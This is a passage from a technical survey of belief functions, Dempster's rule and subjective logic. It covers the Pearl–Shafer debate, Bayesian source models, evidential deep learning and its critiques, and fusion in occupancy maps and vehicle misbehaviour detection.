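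In Pearl's example, Mary has made either a ham or a turkey sandwich, and Peter will guess which by tossing a fair coin. Paul gets $1,000 if Peter is right. Paul's belief that he will win is 0, since neither result of the toss guarantees it. If Mary tells him which sandwich she made, his belief rises to 1/2, whether it is ham or turkey. Someone who acted on such beliefs would pay for Mary's answer, although it is useless. The beliefs violate what Pearl calls the "sandwich principle". Under this principle, if two opposite assumptions lead to two degrees of belief in a claim, the belief held without either assumption should lie between them.

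Smets rejects both the sandwich principle and any link between belief and an underlying probability. In an example of his that Pearl discusses, one of three potential killers will strike, and each independently picks a gun with probability 0.2. Nobody knows how the killer is chosen. Belief that the killer will use a gun is 0.2³ = 0.008, because a gun is certain only when all three pick guns. Smets defends this figure by imagining that someone who prefers knives selects the killer after seeing the weapons. Pearl points out that if we know the killer is selected before the weapons are picked, the probability must be 0.2, whoever is selected. He doubts that belief functions can express this knowledge.

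Smets has a better answer for decisions, since his pignistic probability is 0.2 for the gun and 1/2 for Paul's win. But it doesn't solve the three prisoners problem, because Art's pignistic probability still rises from 1/3 to 1/2 whichever name he hears.

The table lists the errors that come from mixing these readings.

| What the number means | How to take in new evidence | Error from mixing readings |
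|---|---|---|
| A bound on a probability | Condition every probability within the bounds | Dempster's rule turns a range from 0 to 1/2 into exactly 1/2 |
| The weight of one body of evidence | Dempster's rule, for distinct evidence | Entering posteriors counts the prior twice |
| The probability that the evidence proves the claim | Dempster's rule, if the evidence must be consistent | Paul treats a belief of 0 as his chance of winning |

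Two further objections concern the theory's foundations. Pei Wang argued in 1994 that the theory cannot both treat ordinary probabilities as a special case of belief functions and let Dempster's rule combine any distinct bodies of evidence. Tchamova and Dezert cite this as a proof that the theory's postulates are inconsistent. The two plants illustrate the difficulty, since their records each give 60 per cent but combine to give 82 per cent. Shafer avoids this result by allowing only one such frequency-based source. Pearl finds the distinction behind this limit hard to define and test. The distinction is clear enough for the plants, where the team need only ask whether a number describes how often the fault occurs or how often the source is right.

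Peter Walley read lower probabilities as the highest prices a person would pay for bets. He recommended updating them by conditioning and warned against Dempster's rule. Shafer replies that prices alone don't show what evidence lies behind them, so they give little guidance to someone trying to turn evidence into numbers. He also says he chose the name "belief function" to avoid suggesting that the numbers are bounds on a true probability. If a witness tells Shafer that a tree fell on his car, and similar witnesses have been right 90 per cent of the time about other matters, he has a 0.9 degree of belief that it fell. He doesn't regard this as a lower bound on the true probability that the tree fell, since he has no evidence from which to construct such a probability.

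### A Bayesian model of the source

The main rival to belief functions is a Bayesian model that treats the source's reliability as another unknown. Take the mechanic whose report gives a belief of 0.8 in a worn bearing, because the mechanic is reliable with probability 0.8. A Bayesian needs two more numbers: the prior probability a of a worn bearing, and the probability q that an unreliable mechanic would say "bearing" whatever the fault. If a reliable mechanic always names the true fault, then

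P(bearing | report) = a · (0.8 + 0.2q) / (0.8a + 0.2q).

The next table shows the results of this formula for the bearing, with the plant's prior of 0.6, and for a rare fault with a prior of 0.01.

| How often an unreliable mechanic names the fault (q) | Common fault, prior 0.6 | Rare fault, prior 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| As often as it occurs (q = a) | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| One time in three | 0.95 | 0.12 |
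| Always | 0.88 | 0.05 |

The first row equals the projected probability b + a·u, so subjective logic agrees with this Bayesian model if an unreliable source names each fault as often as it occurs. The last row is the result of combining the mechanic's masses with the prior by Dempster's rule. It corresponds to an unreliable mechanic who would have said the same thing whatever the fault was, like the guard who names Carl whenever he can.

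Changing q has little effect on the Bayesian probability of the common fault, but it lowers that of the rare fault from 0.80 to 0.05. Belief stays at 0.8 in every case. If a second independent mechanic also reports the rare fault, belief rises to 0.96, but the Bayesian probability with q = 1/3 is only 0.63.

The right row depends on how the source fails. A mechanic who names the usual fault without opening the pump will rarely name an unusual one by mistake, so a report of a rare fault deserves attention. If a faulty sensor raises false alarms at a fixed rate, most of its alarms for a rare fault are false. The team can measure that rate by running the sensor on pumps without faults. An explicit model can also represent a cause that two sources share, such as a cable, and a source that is consistently wrong.

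Shafer objects that such a model often requires invented probabilities. Nobody has records of how often trees fall on his car, or of how often an unreliable witness would claim that one had. Adding a probability for the tree also makes it harder to justify treating two witnesses' reliabilities as independent after they testify, because both depend on whether the tree fell. He would rather use the one number supported by evidence than let guesses outweigh it.

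This is the best argument for belief functions. It is sound as long as the result only summarises the testimony, but much weaker when someone has to act. If reasonable values of a and q give anything from 0.05 to 0.80, the team needs to know that range before it dismantles a pump, and a belief of 0.8 doesn't show it.

### Sets of probabilities

An analyst who can't choose one value for q or α can keep all the reasonable values and calculate a result for each. This approach can express some knowledge that belief functions can't, such as when the team knows only that no fault accounts for more than half of the cases. Pearl gives a similar example with three answers, each with a probability between 0 and 1/2. If each answer has a plausibility of 1/2, each pair of answers must have a belief of 1/2. Since the single answers have no belief, each of the three pairs would need a mass of 1/2, for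 a total of 1.5, but masses must add up to 1.

Sets of probabilities also have problems. One is dilation, in which evidence widens the range of probabilities. Before the guard speaks, Art's probability of dying is exactly 1/3, but after either answer it ranges from 0 to 1/2. Another problem is belief inertia, in which a range is so wide that evidence can't narrow it. If Art can't rule out guards who always name Carl, even 1,000 identical answers leave the range at 0 to 1/2.

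Smith (2022) argues in *Respecting evidence* that belief functions avoid both problems and are simpler and easier to interpret. Dempster's rule does keep Art's belief from widening, but only by moving it to 1/2, which is hard to defend. The wider range is less informative, but it still includes 1/3.

Fagin and Halpern's formulas also need care when evidence arrives in stages. Pearl points out that conditioning on one fact and then on another can give a different result from conditioning on both at once. Shafer explains that this happens when an analyst stores only the bounds after the first step. An analyst who keeps the whole set of probabilities gets the same result in either order.

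### Choosing between them

A Bayesian model is usually easier to build when the team has fault records and an error table for each source. It is also better suited to general rules with exceptions. Pearl shows that encoding such rules as masses can lead to unjustified conclusions. Suppose a worn bearing usually makes a pump noisy, and a soft mounting usually makes it quiet. The analyst assigns a mass of 0.8 to "not worn or noisy" and 0.8 to "not soft-mounted or quiet". If the analyst then learns only that the pump has a soft mounting, Dempster's rule gives a belief of 0.64 that the bearing isn't worn, even though the mounting is unrelated to wear. In a Bayesian network, the analyst can state that mounting and wear are independent.

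Masses are easier to assign than probabilities when reports point to groups of answers and nobody has a basis for dividing belief within a group. In an example like one of Smith's, a detective whose evidence makes a male culprit twice as likely as a female one can put 2/3 on the set of men and 1/3 on the set of women, whereas a Bayesian would have to give every suspect a probability. A Bayesian can still use likelihoods to record that a report doesn't distinguish between two faults, and leave the prior until later.

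Bayesian probabilities are also easier to check against past cases. A belief of 0.8 doesn't predict how often the fault will be present unless the team treats it as a probability or converts it into one. The team can still check the inputs to that belief, such as how often the mechanic was right.

Whether a belief function or a Bayesian posterior is easier to defend depends on the question being asked. An auditor who wants to know how far the documents support a claim may reasonably prefer a belief function to a posterior that rests on an invented prior. A plant manager who wants to know how likely a breakdown is needs a probability, and the team should be ready to show how that probability changes with the prior and the sources' error rates.

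If the team has a defensible prior and can put limits on those error rates, it should start with the Bayesian model and run it over the whole plausible range. Masses make sense if nobody can set those limits and the purpose is to record what each source supports.

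## Neural networks that output opinions

The pump team could look up how often each of its sources had been right, but a neural network that classifies a sound recording gives no such count for that recording. Its last step is usually the softmax function, which turns the raw outputs into positive scores that sum to 1 over the classes and so leaves none of that total for "don't know". *Evidential deep learning* trains the network to output an opinion instead.

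*Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir, 2018) introduced the method and illustrated the problem by gradually rotating a handwritten 1. An ordinary network classified it as a 2 at rotations of 60 to 100 degrees and as a 5 at 110 to 130 degrees, with high probability each time. The evidential network became much more uncertain from about 50 degrees.

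### From network outputs to an opinion

Sensoy and colleagues replaced the softmax step with one that only prevents negative outputs. They read the k outputs as amounts of evidence e for the k classes:

b(x) = e(x) / S,  u = k / S,  S = Σ e + k.

This is the usual conversion from counts, with equal base rates and a prior weight W equal to the number of classes. If there are ten classes and the only evidence is 40 units for one of them, S is 50, b for that class is 0.8 and u is 0.2.

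However, nobody counted 40 observations. The network outputs whatever numbers reduce its training loss, so the meaning of u depends on that loss. For each training example, Sensoy and colleagues use

loss = Σ (y(x) − p(x))² + Σ p(x)(1 − p(x)) / (S + 1),

where y(x) is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and p(x) = (e(x) + 1) / S is the projected probability. The first sum measures the error and the second is the variance of the matching Dirichlet distribution.

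The training loss includes a penalty for misleading evidence. To calculate it, the program sets the evidence for the correct class to zero and compares the remaining Dirichlet distribution with a flat one, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The weight of the penalty rises from 0 to 1 over the first ten passes through the training data, because applying it fully from the start could push the network towards "don't know" before it has learned anything.

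Suppose there are three classes and the network outputs evidence (9, 0, 0). If the first class is correct, the loss is 0.06. If another class is correct, the loss is 1.56 plus a penalty of 2.29, or 3.85. With no evidence, the loss is 0.83 whichever class is correct. With the full penalty, outputting 9 units of evidence therefore lowers the expected loss only if the network is right at least 80 per cent of the time. Without the penalty, 49 per cent would be enough.

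The penalty doesn't limit evidence for the correct class. If the labels for some kind of input are never ambiguous, raising that evidence from 9 to 99 reduces the loss, and so does every later increase. The final amount of evidence then depends on the network's capacity and on when training stops.

In the 2018 tests, the evidential network classified 99.3 per cent of handwritten digits correctly, against 99.4 for softmax. On five classes of small photographs it scored 83 per cent, against 76 for softmax, 79 for an ensemble of separately trained networks, and 84 for dropout, which randomly switches off parts of one network and averages the results. The evidential network was also less confident than the others about letters and photographs from five classes missing from its training. The other methods have no u, so that comparison used the spread of the projected probabilities and provides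 little evidence about u itself.

### Fusing several views

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Trusted Multi-View Classification with Dynamic Evidential Fusion*, train one evidential network for each "view" of an object, such as a photograph and its caption. They combine the opinions with a reduced form of Dempster's rule. Since each opinion has mass only on single classes and the whole frame, the rule needs just two formulas:

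b(x) = [b₁(x)b₂(x) + b₁(x)u₂ + b₂(x)u₁] / (1 − K),

u = u₁u₂ / (1 − K).

Suppose two views of a three-class problem give evidence (9, 0, 0) and (3, 0, 0). The first opinion has b = 0.75 and u = 0.25, and the second has b = 0.5 and u = 0.5. They don't conflict, so the fused belief is 0.375 + 0.375 + 0.125 = 0.875, and u is 0.125. Cumulative fusion instead adds the evidence, which gives 12 units, with b = 0.8 and u = 0.2.

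As with the yes/no opinions earlier, Dempster's rule returns more evidence than the sources provided. It turns 12 units into 21 in this example, and 45 units into 3,069 when there are five views of 9 units each. These totals are too high if the views share a camera or a labelling error.

Han and colleagues train the separate opinions and the fused opinion together. If one view's evidence is on an unsuitable scale, this can increase the training loss of the fused opinion, so training can correct the scale. Combining networks that are already trained, such as those from different suppliers, lacks this advantage.

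They also prove that adding a view never increases u, but a lower u can be misleading when the views disagree. The table compares the agreeing pair above with a pair that gives (9, 0, 0) and (0, 9, 0).

| Method | Agreeing views: first class, u | Contradictory views: first class, second class, u |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced Dempster's rule | 0.875, 0.125 | 0.43, 0.43, 0.14 |
| Adding the evidence | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.43, 0.43, 0.14 |
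| Averaging the evidence | 0.67, 0.33 | 0.375, 0.375, 0.25 |

Each contradictory view has u = 0.25. Combining them with either of the first two methods reduces u to 0.14, so a system that asks for help only when u is high would be less likely to ask after the contradiction than before it. Averaging keeps u at 0.25.

Other approaches assign conflicting belief differently. Kempkes and colleagues describe a disjunctive rule, which assigns each product of masses to the union of the two sets instead of their intersection. For the contradictory views, it puts 0.56 on "first or second class" and 0.44 on the frame. The rule is suitable when at least one view is right, but a single dead view would move all the mass to the frame. Letting each network support sets of classes might also reduce the conflict, as it did for the single measurements in *Negation-Aware Weighted Information Fusion for Reliable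 Evidential Reasoning*.

Han and colleagues tested their method on six datasets, running each method 30 times. The table shows percentage accuracy on four of the datasets. The ensemble and the single evidential network used only the best view.

| Dataset | Ensemble, best view | Evidential network, best view | Fused views | Fused views plus pseudo-view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98.30 | 97.67 | 98.51 | 98.75 |
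| Objects (Caltech101) | 91.60 | 90.84 | 92.93 | 92.83 |
| Scenes (Scene15) | 39.12 | 46.41 | 67.74 | 71.61 |
| Human actions (HMDB) | 57.93 | 59.88 | 65.26 | 69.43 |

The large gains on scenes and actions show that the extra views contain useful information. The table can't show whether Dempster's rule combines that information better than averaging would, because its baselines didn't receive the extra views.

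The "pseudo-view" is an additional network that receives the joined features of all the views. It increased accuracy on five of the six datasets, probably because it can learn how features from different views interact. But all its evidence comes from features that the other networks also use, so Dempster's rule counts that evidence twice, which can make u too small even when accuracy improves.

### Whether u measures lack of knowledge

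To be useful, u should fall as the network sees more examples. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, turned this into two requirements. The learner's expected uncertainty should never rise as the sample grows, and with unlimited data the learner should settle on the true probabilities.

They proved that common losses fail without a penalty. In the loss above, for any fixed probabilities, a larger S makes the variance term smaller, so infinite evidence gives the lowest loss, even after ten examples. The penalty prevents this, but its weight λ then affects how certain the network appears.

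Bengs and colleagues simulated this with tosses of a fair coin and ten runs per setting. They measured the spread of the learner's distribution over the chance of heads on a scale from 0 (complete certainty) to 9.97 (a flat distribution).

| Penalty weight λ | 10 tosses | 1,000 tosses | 100,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 4.9 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 9.2 | 6.0 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 9.6 | 6.4 | 3.2 |
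| 10 | 10.0 | 8.2 | 4.9 |

The uncertainty falls with more tosses in every row except the first, so the simulation is a weaker criticism than the theory. Its results match a penalty applied once for the whole dataset, whereas evidential networks usually apply it to every example.

Even so, no single λ works for every coin. After 100,000 tosses, ordinary Bayesian updating from a flat prior would give a spread of about 2.7 for the fair coin, which matches λ = 0.5. For a coin that lands heads 5 per cent of the time, it would give about 1.5, which requires λ = 0.1. With λ = 0.5, the learner would treat 100,000 tosses of the biased coin as if there had been about 19,000.

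Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, found an error in the proofs of two of the theorems about penalised losses. One of those theorems, on small values of λ, fails once the error is corrected. But they replaced the other with a stronger result. For a large family of losses that apply the penalty to all the evidence, the ideal network outputs

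e(x) = (1/λ) · P(x | input),

where P(x | input) is the true probability of class x for that input. The total evidence is then 1/λ for every familiar input, however many examples the network has seen. With ten classes, u is 0.09 at λ = 0.01 and 0.001 at λ = 0.0001. Sensoy's squared-error loss also leads to a fixed target when the penalty covers all the evidence, though without such a simple formula.

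Shen and colleagues checked this by training networks on samples of different sizes. Test accuracy rose with more data, but the measured uncertainty stayed almost constant.

Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, compared the learned uncertainty with a reference. They drew 100 training sets from a known simulation, trained an ordinary network on each, and used the spread of the 100 predictions as the reference for how uncertain a network should be. The task had one input and a yes/no answer, with training sets of 100, 500 or 1,000 examples.

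Without a penalty, an evidential network with a loss like Sensoy's was almost certain everywhere. In longer runs, its evidence was still growing after 15,000 passes through the data. Adding the penalty widened the network's uncertainty range, but the range still didn't match the reference, especially for inputs outside the range of the training data. The paper describes the penalty weight, λ, as setting an "uncertainty budget" for the training examples. None of the six values tested, from 0 to 0.5, noticeably reduced the mismatch.

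Jürgens and colleagues acknowledge that the reference isn't a perfect standard, because a different network design would give a different spread. But it does depend on the amount of data, which is the minimum that fusion requires of u.

This problem is worse for fusion than for many other uses. Suppose two ten-class networks follow Shen's formula and were trained on the same amount of data, one with λ = 0.01 and the other with λ = 0.001. They output 100 and 1,000 units of evidence. If each assigns all its evidence to a different class, both Dempster's rule and cumulative fusion give the second network's class ten times as much belief as the first's, only because λ was set differently before training.

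The name "evidential deep learning" also covers several losses, and a result for one may not hold for another. Sensoy and colleagues tried a cross-entropy version and rejected it because it produced excessively high beliefs and less stable results. Han and colleagues use that version, and so does *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025), an evaluation of uncertainty estimates for yes/no classifiers.

### Replies and repairs

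The best defence of the method is that many tasks need only a ranking. To detect unfamiliar inputs, a program only has to assign them more uncertainty than familiar ones, on any scale. Jürgens and colleagues think this probably explains the method's good results in detection. Shen and colleagues go further and interpret evidential networks as detectors of unfamiliar inputs, since training can make total evidence large for familiar inputs and small for others. In their tests, smaller values of λ always improved detection, which makes sense for a detector but not for a measure of knowledge.

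Their 2024 comparison used AUROC, the chance that a random unfamiliar image receives a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one. A score of 50 per cent is no better than guessing. Sensoy's method, trained on CIFAR10, a set of photographs in ten classes, averaged about 93 per cent across four kinds of unfamiliar or damaged image and scored 98.7 on damaged images alone. When trained on CIFAR100, which has a hundred classes, it scored only 50.5 on damaged images. A single network trained to imitate an ensemble scored 68.4 on that test.

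Shen and colleagues recommend this kind of imitation as a fix. They train many networks on random subsets of the data, then train one more network to output a Dirichlet distribution that matches the spread of their predictions. The final network's uncertainty fell towards zero as the training set grew. On CIFAR10 it also detected unfamiliar images slightly better than Sensoy's method, with an average of about 95. The drawback is the extra training, and in tests with 5 to 100 networks, using more of them improved the results.

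This repair also answers part of a broader objection. In 2023, Bengs and two colleagues argued that essentially no loss of the usual form can reward a learner for reporting its uncertainty accurately if the loss compares the learner's distribution only with observed labels. Shen and colleagues reply that the result doesn't apply when the learner is trained to match a target distribution, which the spread of an ensemble provides.

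*Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning* proposes a smaller change, adjusting the prior weight. This alone doesn't make the amount of evidence depend on how much data the network has seen.

Letting the network output masses on sets of classes doesn't avoid the problem either. Kempkes and colleagues train their quantum circuits with a loss that they adapted from an ordinary classifier:

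loss = λ · Σ (Pl(x) − y(x))² − (1 − λ) · log Pl(correct class).

The second term rewards plausibility for the correct class but doesn't penalise plausibility for the others. At λ = 0, a circuit could therefore assign full plausibility to every class without penalty. In the paper's test on a handwritten 3, smaller values of λ moved mass to larger sets. Here too, a training setting partly determines how much ignorance the model outputs.

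### Language and vision-language models

Recent systems apply these methods to parts of larger models. *E2S-Pruner* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses Dempster's rule inside a vision-language model, which answers questions about images. Such a model divides an image into small pieces called visual tokens (576 in LLaVA-1.5-7B). Processing them all is slow, so E2S-Pruner selects which ones to keep.

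For each token, the frame is {important, unimportant}. The sources are the model's attention heads, which are components that each compute how strongly the text relates to each visual token. The program converts each head's attention into a score between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means average attention. It then calculates a reliability ρ, which is high when the heads' scores are far from 0.5 and close to one another. With an average score p, the masses are

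m(important) = ρp,  m(unimportant) = ρ(1 − p),  m(Θ) = 1 − ρ.

If four heads give scores of 0.87, 0.91, 0.85 and 0.89, the formulas assign 0.64 to "important", 0.09 to "unimportant" and 0.27 to the frame. If the scores are 0.91, 0.83, 0.08 and 0.12, the formulas assign more than 0.99 to the frame. Disagreement between heads therefore becomes uncertainty before fusion, which avoids the misleading fall in u that contradictory views produced earlier.

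The program then combines the masses from early, middle and late layers by Dempster's rule. It gives each token the priority

q = 1 − (1 − Pl(important)) · (1 − K).

High conflict between layers raises the priority. This is a sensible precaution, because a deleted token can't contribute to the answer later.

LLaVA-1.5-7B kept 98.0 per cent of its performance across the benchmarks with an average of 192 tokens, 96.8 per cent with 128 and 90.6 per cent with 64. At 128 tokens it ran almost twice as fast. These figures are for the whole system, which also gives a bonus to tokens spread across the image.

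Dempster's rule requires distinct sources, and the layers aren't distinct because each one works on the output of the one before. Combining them anyway makes the result overconfident, but this matters less here than in a diagnosis because the program only ranks the tokens and keeps the best ones.

Fusing the answers of language models is harder, because users may want to know how likely the fused answer is to be true. The 2026 hallucination detector that combines three opinions about each element of an answer has an advantage, because one opinion comes from a program that compares the answer with a source text. Asking one model the same question ten times gives no such independent check, and different models can repeat the same false claim if they learned it from the same web pages. The earlier test for shared errors also works for language models, using questions with known answers.

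### Testing u before fusion

A team can start by retraining the network on a tenth of its data. The uncertainty u should then rise clearly on familiar inputs. If u barely changes, or if it changes much more when λ is changed tenfold with the same data, the team shouldn't treat the network's evidence as a count.

The team can also estimate the evidence from repeated training. Suppose it retrains a yes/no classifier on 50 random resamples of the training set, and for one recording the predictions average p = 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The matching Beta distribution has

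S = p(1 − p) / variance − 1 = 0.09 / 0.01 − 1 = 8.

Subtracting the prior weight of 2 leaves 6 units of evidence, so u = 2/8 = 0.25. If the evidential network outputs 100 units for the same recording, its u of 0.02 is far too small. The team could use the estimate from the retrained networks in the fusion instead, though it won't reveal an error that the whole training set shares.

The most direct test of whether two networks' amounts of evidence are comparable uses held-out cases in which they favour different answers. Suppose there are 110 such cases in which the first network outputs about ten times as much evidence as the second, and one of the two is right each time. With equal base rates and little uncertainty left, fusion would make the first network's answer about ten times as probable as the second's, so the first should be right in about 100 cases. If it is right in only 60, the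 ratio of their evidence is misleading, even if each network looks well calibrated on its own.

To test whether u improves the fused result, the team can give every case the network's average total evidence, keep each case's proportions between classes, and fuse again. If accuracy and calibration stay the same, the differences in u from case to case weren't helping. The team should also compare the results with a plain average of softmax probabilities on the same cases, giving every method all the views.

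Finally, the team should damage one input at a time, for example by muffling a microphone, and check that only the affected network's u rises and that the fused answer moves towards the undamaged sources. The test should use the team's own classes and kinds of damage, since results from public datasets may not carry over.

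## Fusion in vehicles, sensor networks and safety arguments

### Maps made of cells

Robots and automated vehicles often map their surroundings as a grid of small cells. Each cell has the frame {occupied, free}, and mass on the whole frame means the cell's state is unknown. The evidence usually comes from lidar, a scanner that measures how far each laser beam travels. A cell that reflects a beam is probably occupied, and a cell that a beam passes through is probably free.

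*Accurate Training Data for Occupancy Map Prediction in Automated Driving* (2024) calculates the masses from the sensor's error rates. Suppose a cell reflected r beams and let q beams through. If p is the chance of a false reflection and n is the chance that a beam misses an object, then

m(occupied) = n^q · (1 − p^r),

m(free) = p^r · (1 − n^q),

and the rest is unknown. With p = 0.1 and n = 0.2, two reflections and one pass put 0.198 on "occupied", 0.008 on "free" and 0.794 on "unknown". Nearly all of that 0.794 is conflict between the reflections and the pass, so the formula is Yager's rule in another form. Dempster's rule would discard the conflict and put 0.95 on "occupied". That is better for a wall that one stray beam seemed to pass through, but worse for a spot that a pedestrian has just left. *Deep Inverse Sensor Models as Priors for evidential Occupancy Mapping* (2020) applies both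 rules to cells of this kind.

The usual alternative is a Bayesian grid, which stores one probability p per cell as log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and adds or subtracts a fixed amount for each beam. Berlenko and Krinkin (2026) compared the two kinds of grid in *Equivalence and Divergence of Bayesian Log-Odds and Dempster's Combination Rule*. In their first experiment, with three simulated robots, the belief-function maps had 12 per cent sharper edges between occupied and free space. But they had chosen the masses and the log-odds separately, so the two grids were not using the same evidence. A single pass lowered the probability of "occupied" from 0.5 to 0.38 in the Bayesian grid and to 0.175 in the belief-function grid.

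They then chose masses that give the same pignistic probability as the Bayesian grid after any single beam. With this change, the belief-function maps had edges 22 per cent less sharp than the Bayesian ones. The next table shows results with the matched masses. Its last two rows use real lidar recordings. The Brier score is the mean squared error of the probabilities, so lower is better.

| Test | Cells classified correctly: Bayesian / Dempster | Brier score: Bayesian / Dempster |
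|---|---|---|
| One simulated robot | 99.3% / 99.1% | 0.024 / 0.030 |
| Three simulated robots | 98.5% / 97.4% | not measured |
| Intel Research Lab | 89.7% / 87.3% | 0.095 / 0.111 |
| Freiburg university building | 96.0% / 95.1% | 0.038 / 0.046 |

The differences hardly affected navigation. A program that planned 500 routes on each kind of simulated map succeeded 99.8 per cent of the time on both, and the clearance from obstacles differed by 0.62 cells on average, or about 6 centimetres. In simulation, Yager's rule produced edges 24 to 31 per cent less sharp than Dempster's because it keeps conflicting cells unknown.

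Berlenko and Krinkin attribute the Bayesian advantage mainly to the rescaling in Dempster's rule, but rescaling can't explain the difference in classification because it never changes whether "occupied" or "free" has the larger mass. The matching is a better explanation. Four passes cancel one reflection in the Bayesian grid, but it takes just over five with the matched masses, because a reflection multiplies the ratio of the two plausibilities by 4.2 and a pass divides it by only 1.32. After one reflection and five passes, a cell's probability of being occupied is therefore 0.38 in the Bayesian grid and 0.51 with the matched masses.

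Their own check supports this. When they matched the beams by normalised plausibility, which Dempster's rule multiplies just as Bayes' rule multiplies likelihoods, the difference in classification disappeared. Dempster's rule then gave slightly sharper edges and a Brier score better by 0.008. In their conclusion, they attribute the better score to the Bayesian grid, but this contradicts their results section. Which grid performed better therefore depended on the matching method, so a comparison of fusion rules should report results under more than one.

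The study does not test the main reason for storing an unknown mass, which is to distinguish unscanned cells from cells with balanced evidence. It scored only cells with at least three observations in the test data, about 13 or 14 per cent of each real map, which excluded the edge of the explored area. A Bayesian grid can also distinguish the two kinds of cell by storing a count of beams. A fair test would give one robot the masses and another the probability and the count, and compare how well each avoids unexplored space.

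Berlenko and Krinkin prove that, under Dempster's rule, a high unknown mass can't by itself reveal moving objects, although engineers have hoped it would. Every informative observation lowers the unknown mass, including one that contradicts the map. The conflict K between successive scans is a better signal. A map of moving objects also needs a way to reduce the influence of old observations. In *Active Inference for an Intelligent Agent in Autonomous Reconnaissance Missions*, Schubert, Kamrani and Gustavi (2025) simulate a drone whose map spreads belief about a target into neighbouring cells as time passes, so an old sighting gradually stops indicating a single location.

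### Messages from other vehicles

Connected vehicles digitally sign their radio messages. A signature shows who sent a message and that nobody altered it, but a sender with a valid key can still report a false position. *A Trust Management and Misbehaviour Detection Mechanism for Multi-Agent Systems* (2019) gives the example of a roadside unit that falsely reports a gap in traffic, so that a car relying on the report has to brake hard.

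In *A flexible, subjective logic-based framework for misbehavior detection in V2V networks* (2014), Dietzel, van der Heijden and colleagues at Ulm University proposed converting the result of each check on a message into an opinion and then fusing the opinions. The frame contains two possibilities, that the message is correct and that it is not. Trust discounting can be used to include opinions about the sender.

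Van der Heijden, Al-Momani and colleagues (2017), in *Enhanced Position Verification for VANETs using Subjective Logic*, tested the idea with two checks on a sender's claimed position. (A VANET is a network of vehicles that communicate directly.) One check asks whether the claimed position is within radio range. If the claimed distance is δ and the expected range is θ, then

u = exp(−(δ − θ)² / 2σ²),

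where σ reflects how much the range varies. The remaining mass goes to belief if δ is at most θ and to disbelief otherwise. The other check uses lists of neighbours that vehicles attach to their messages. If the sender claims to be close to another vehicle, that vehicle's list should include the sender. Its uncertainty falls as more neighbours become available, as exp(−n/10) for n neighbours, and the rest is divided between belief and disbelief according to how many lists include the sender.

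They chose cumulative fusion as a simple starting point. Fusing plain yes/no answers with u = 0 would have gained nothing, because two checks that disagreed would average to 0.5. They simulated traffic in Luxembourg, with between 1 and 30 per cent of the vehicles sending false positions. The fused result had slightly lower rates of missed attacks and false alarms than the original range check, though they show the rates only in graphs. The fused result missed most attackers who shifted their position slightly.

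The range formula probably makes those attackers harder to catch. A claimed position inside radio range could come from an honest sender or from a liar who picked a nearby spot. With θ = 400 metres and, for illustration, σ = 100 metres, a claimed distance of 100 metres gets a belief of 0.99, equivalent to 178 observations in its favour. If ten neighbours all fail to list the sender, that counts as only 3.4 observations against the claim, and the fused belief is still 0.97. It would be safer to leave most of the mass uncommitted whenever the claimed position is within range.

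The base rate needs testing too. They set it to 0.5, as if half of all messages were false. If four neighbours fail to list a sender and there is no other evidence, the message has a probability of 0.34 of being correct. With a base rate of 0.99, the probability rises to 0.66, so a system that rejects messages below 0.5 would accept it. Van der Heijden, Lukaseder and Kargl (2018) later published *VeReMi*, a dataset for comparing such detectors.

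European projects have continued this work. Hermann, Trkulja and colleagues (2024), in *WIP*, propose a method that uses a vehicle's risk assessment to assess trust in its internal networks. CORDIS's *Continuous and Efficient Cooperative Trust Management for Resilient CCAM* describes CONNECT, an EU project that began in 2022 to assess trust between vehicles and roadside systems. Its evidence includes alarms from misbehaviour detectors and checks on whether software is intact. According to CORDIS, the project's framework uses subjective logic and compares the resulting trust level with the level the task requires.

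*A Framework for Dynamic Trustworthiness Assessment in Cooperative and Automated Vehicles* (2025), from the industry group 5GAA, applies this comparison to a car that must decide whether to brake because of another vehicle's message. It sets separate thresholds for belief, disbelief and uncertainty, and allows methods other than subjective logic. Separate thresholds are useful because the opinions (0.7, 0, 0.3) and (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) both have a projected probability of 0.85 at a base rate of 0.5. In the first case the car lacks evidence and could check its own radar, while in the second it has some evidence that the message is false.

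CCAM Partnership's *CONNECT* reports that the project tried its framework in three scenarios. At intersections, the framework filtered out untrustworthy data. The slow-traffic detection scenario showed the importance of not counting evidence twice when several systems share it. The summary gives no detection or false-alarm rates, so it is hard to judge how much the framework improves on simpler checks.

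Abasıkeleş-Turgut (2026), in *IPEK*, does give error rates, from a simulation outside these projects. The simulated attackers are strategic. Some report potholes honestly to build a reputation and then lie about serious accidents, and some also give false feedback about other vehicles. The method assesses whether each vehicle is trustworthy or a risk. Vehicles that witness an event rate those that reported it, and a central authority converts the ratings into masses. Ratings count for less if they come from a vehicle that has low trust or regularly disagrees with the other witnesses.

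The authority combines the ratings with Yager's rule so that a vehicle's reputation can still change. Suppose a vehicle has a mass of 0.99 on "trustworthy" and new feedback puts 0.8 on "risk". As with the map cell, Dempster's rule leaves 0.95 on "trustworthy", while Yager's rule leaves 0.20 and makes most of the rest uncommitted. False feedback can damage an honest vehicle's reputation just as quickly, so the authority also has to check the credibility of whoever gave it.

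When up to 25 per cent of vehicles were attackers, the new system wrongly flagged 0.9 to 15.5 per cent of honest vehicles, depending on the attack. Beta reputation, which is close to a plain average of good and bad ratings, wrongly flagged 7.8 to 49.7 per cent, and a weighted-average method 26.0 to 41.4 per cent. The new system also had a significantly higher F1 score than both under all eight attacks, but it took longer than beta reputation to detect attackers. These comparisons don't show how much Yager's rule contributed, because the new system also penalises lies about serious events more heavily and checks the credibility of feedback.

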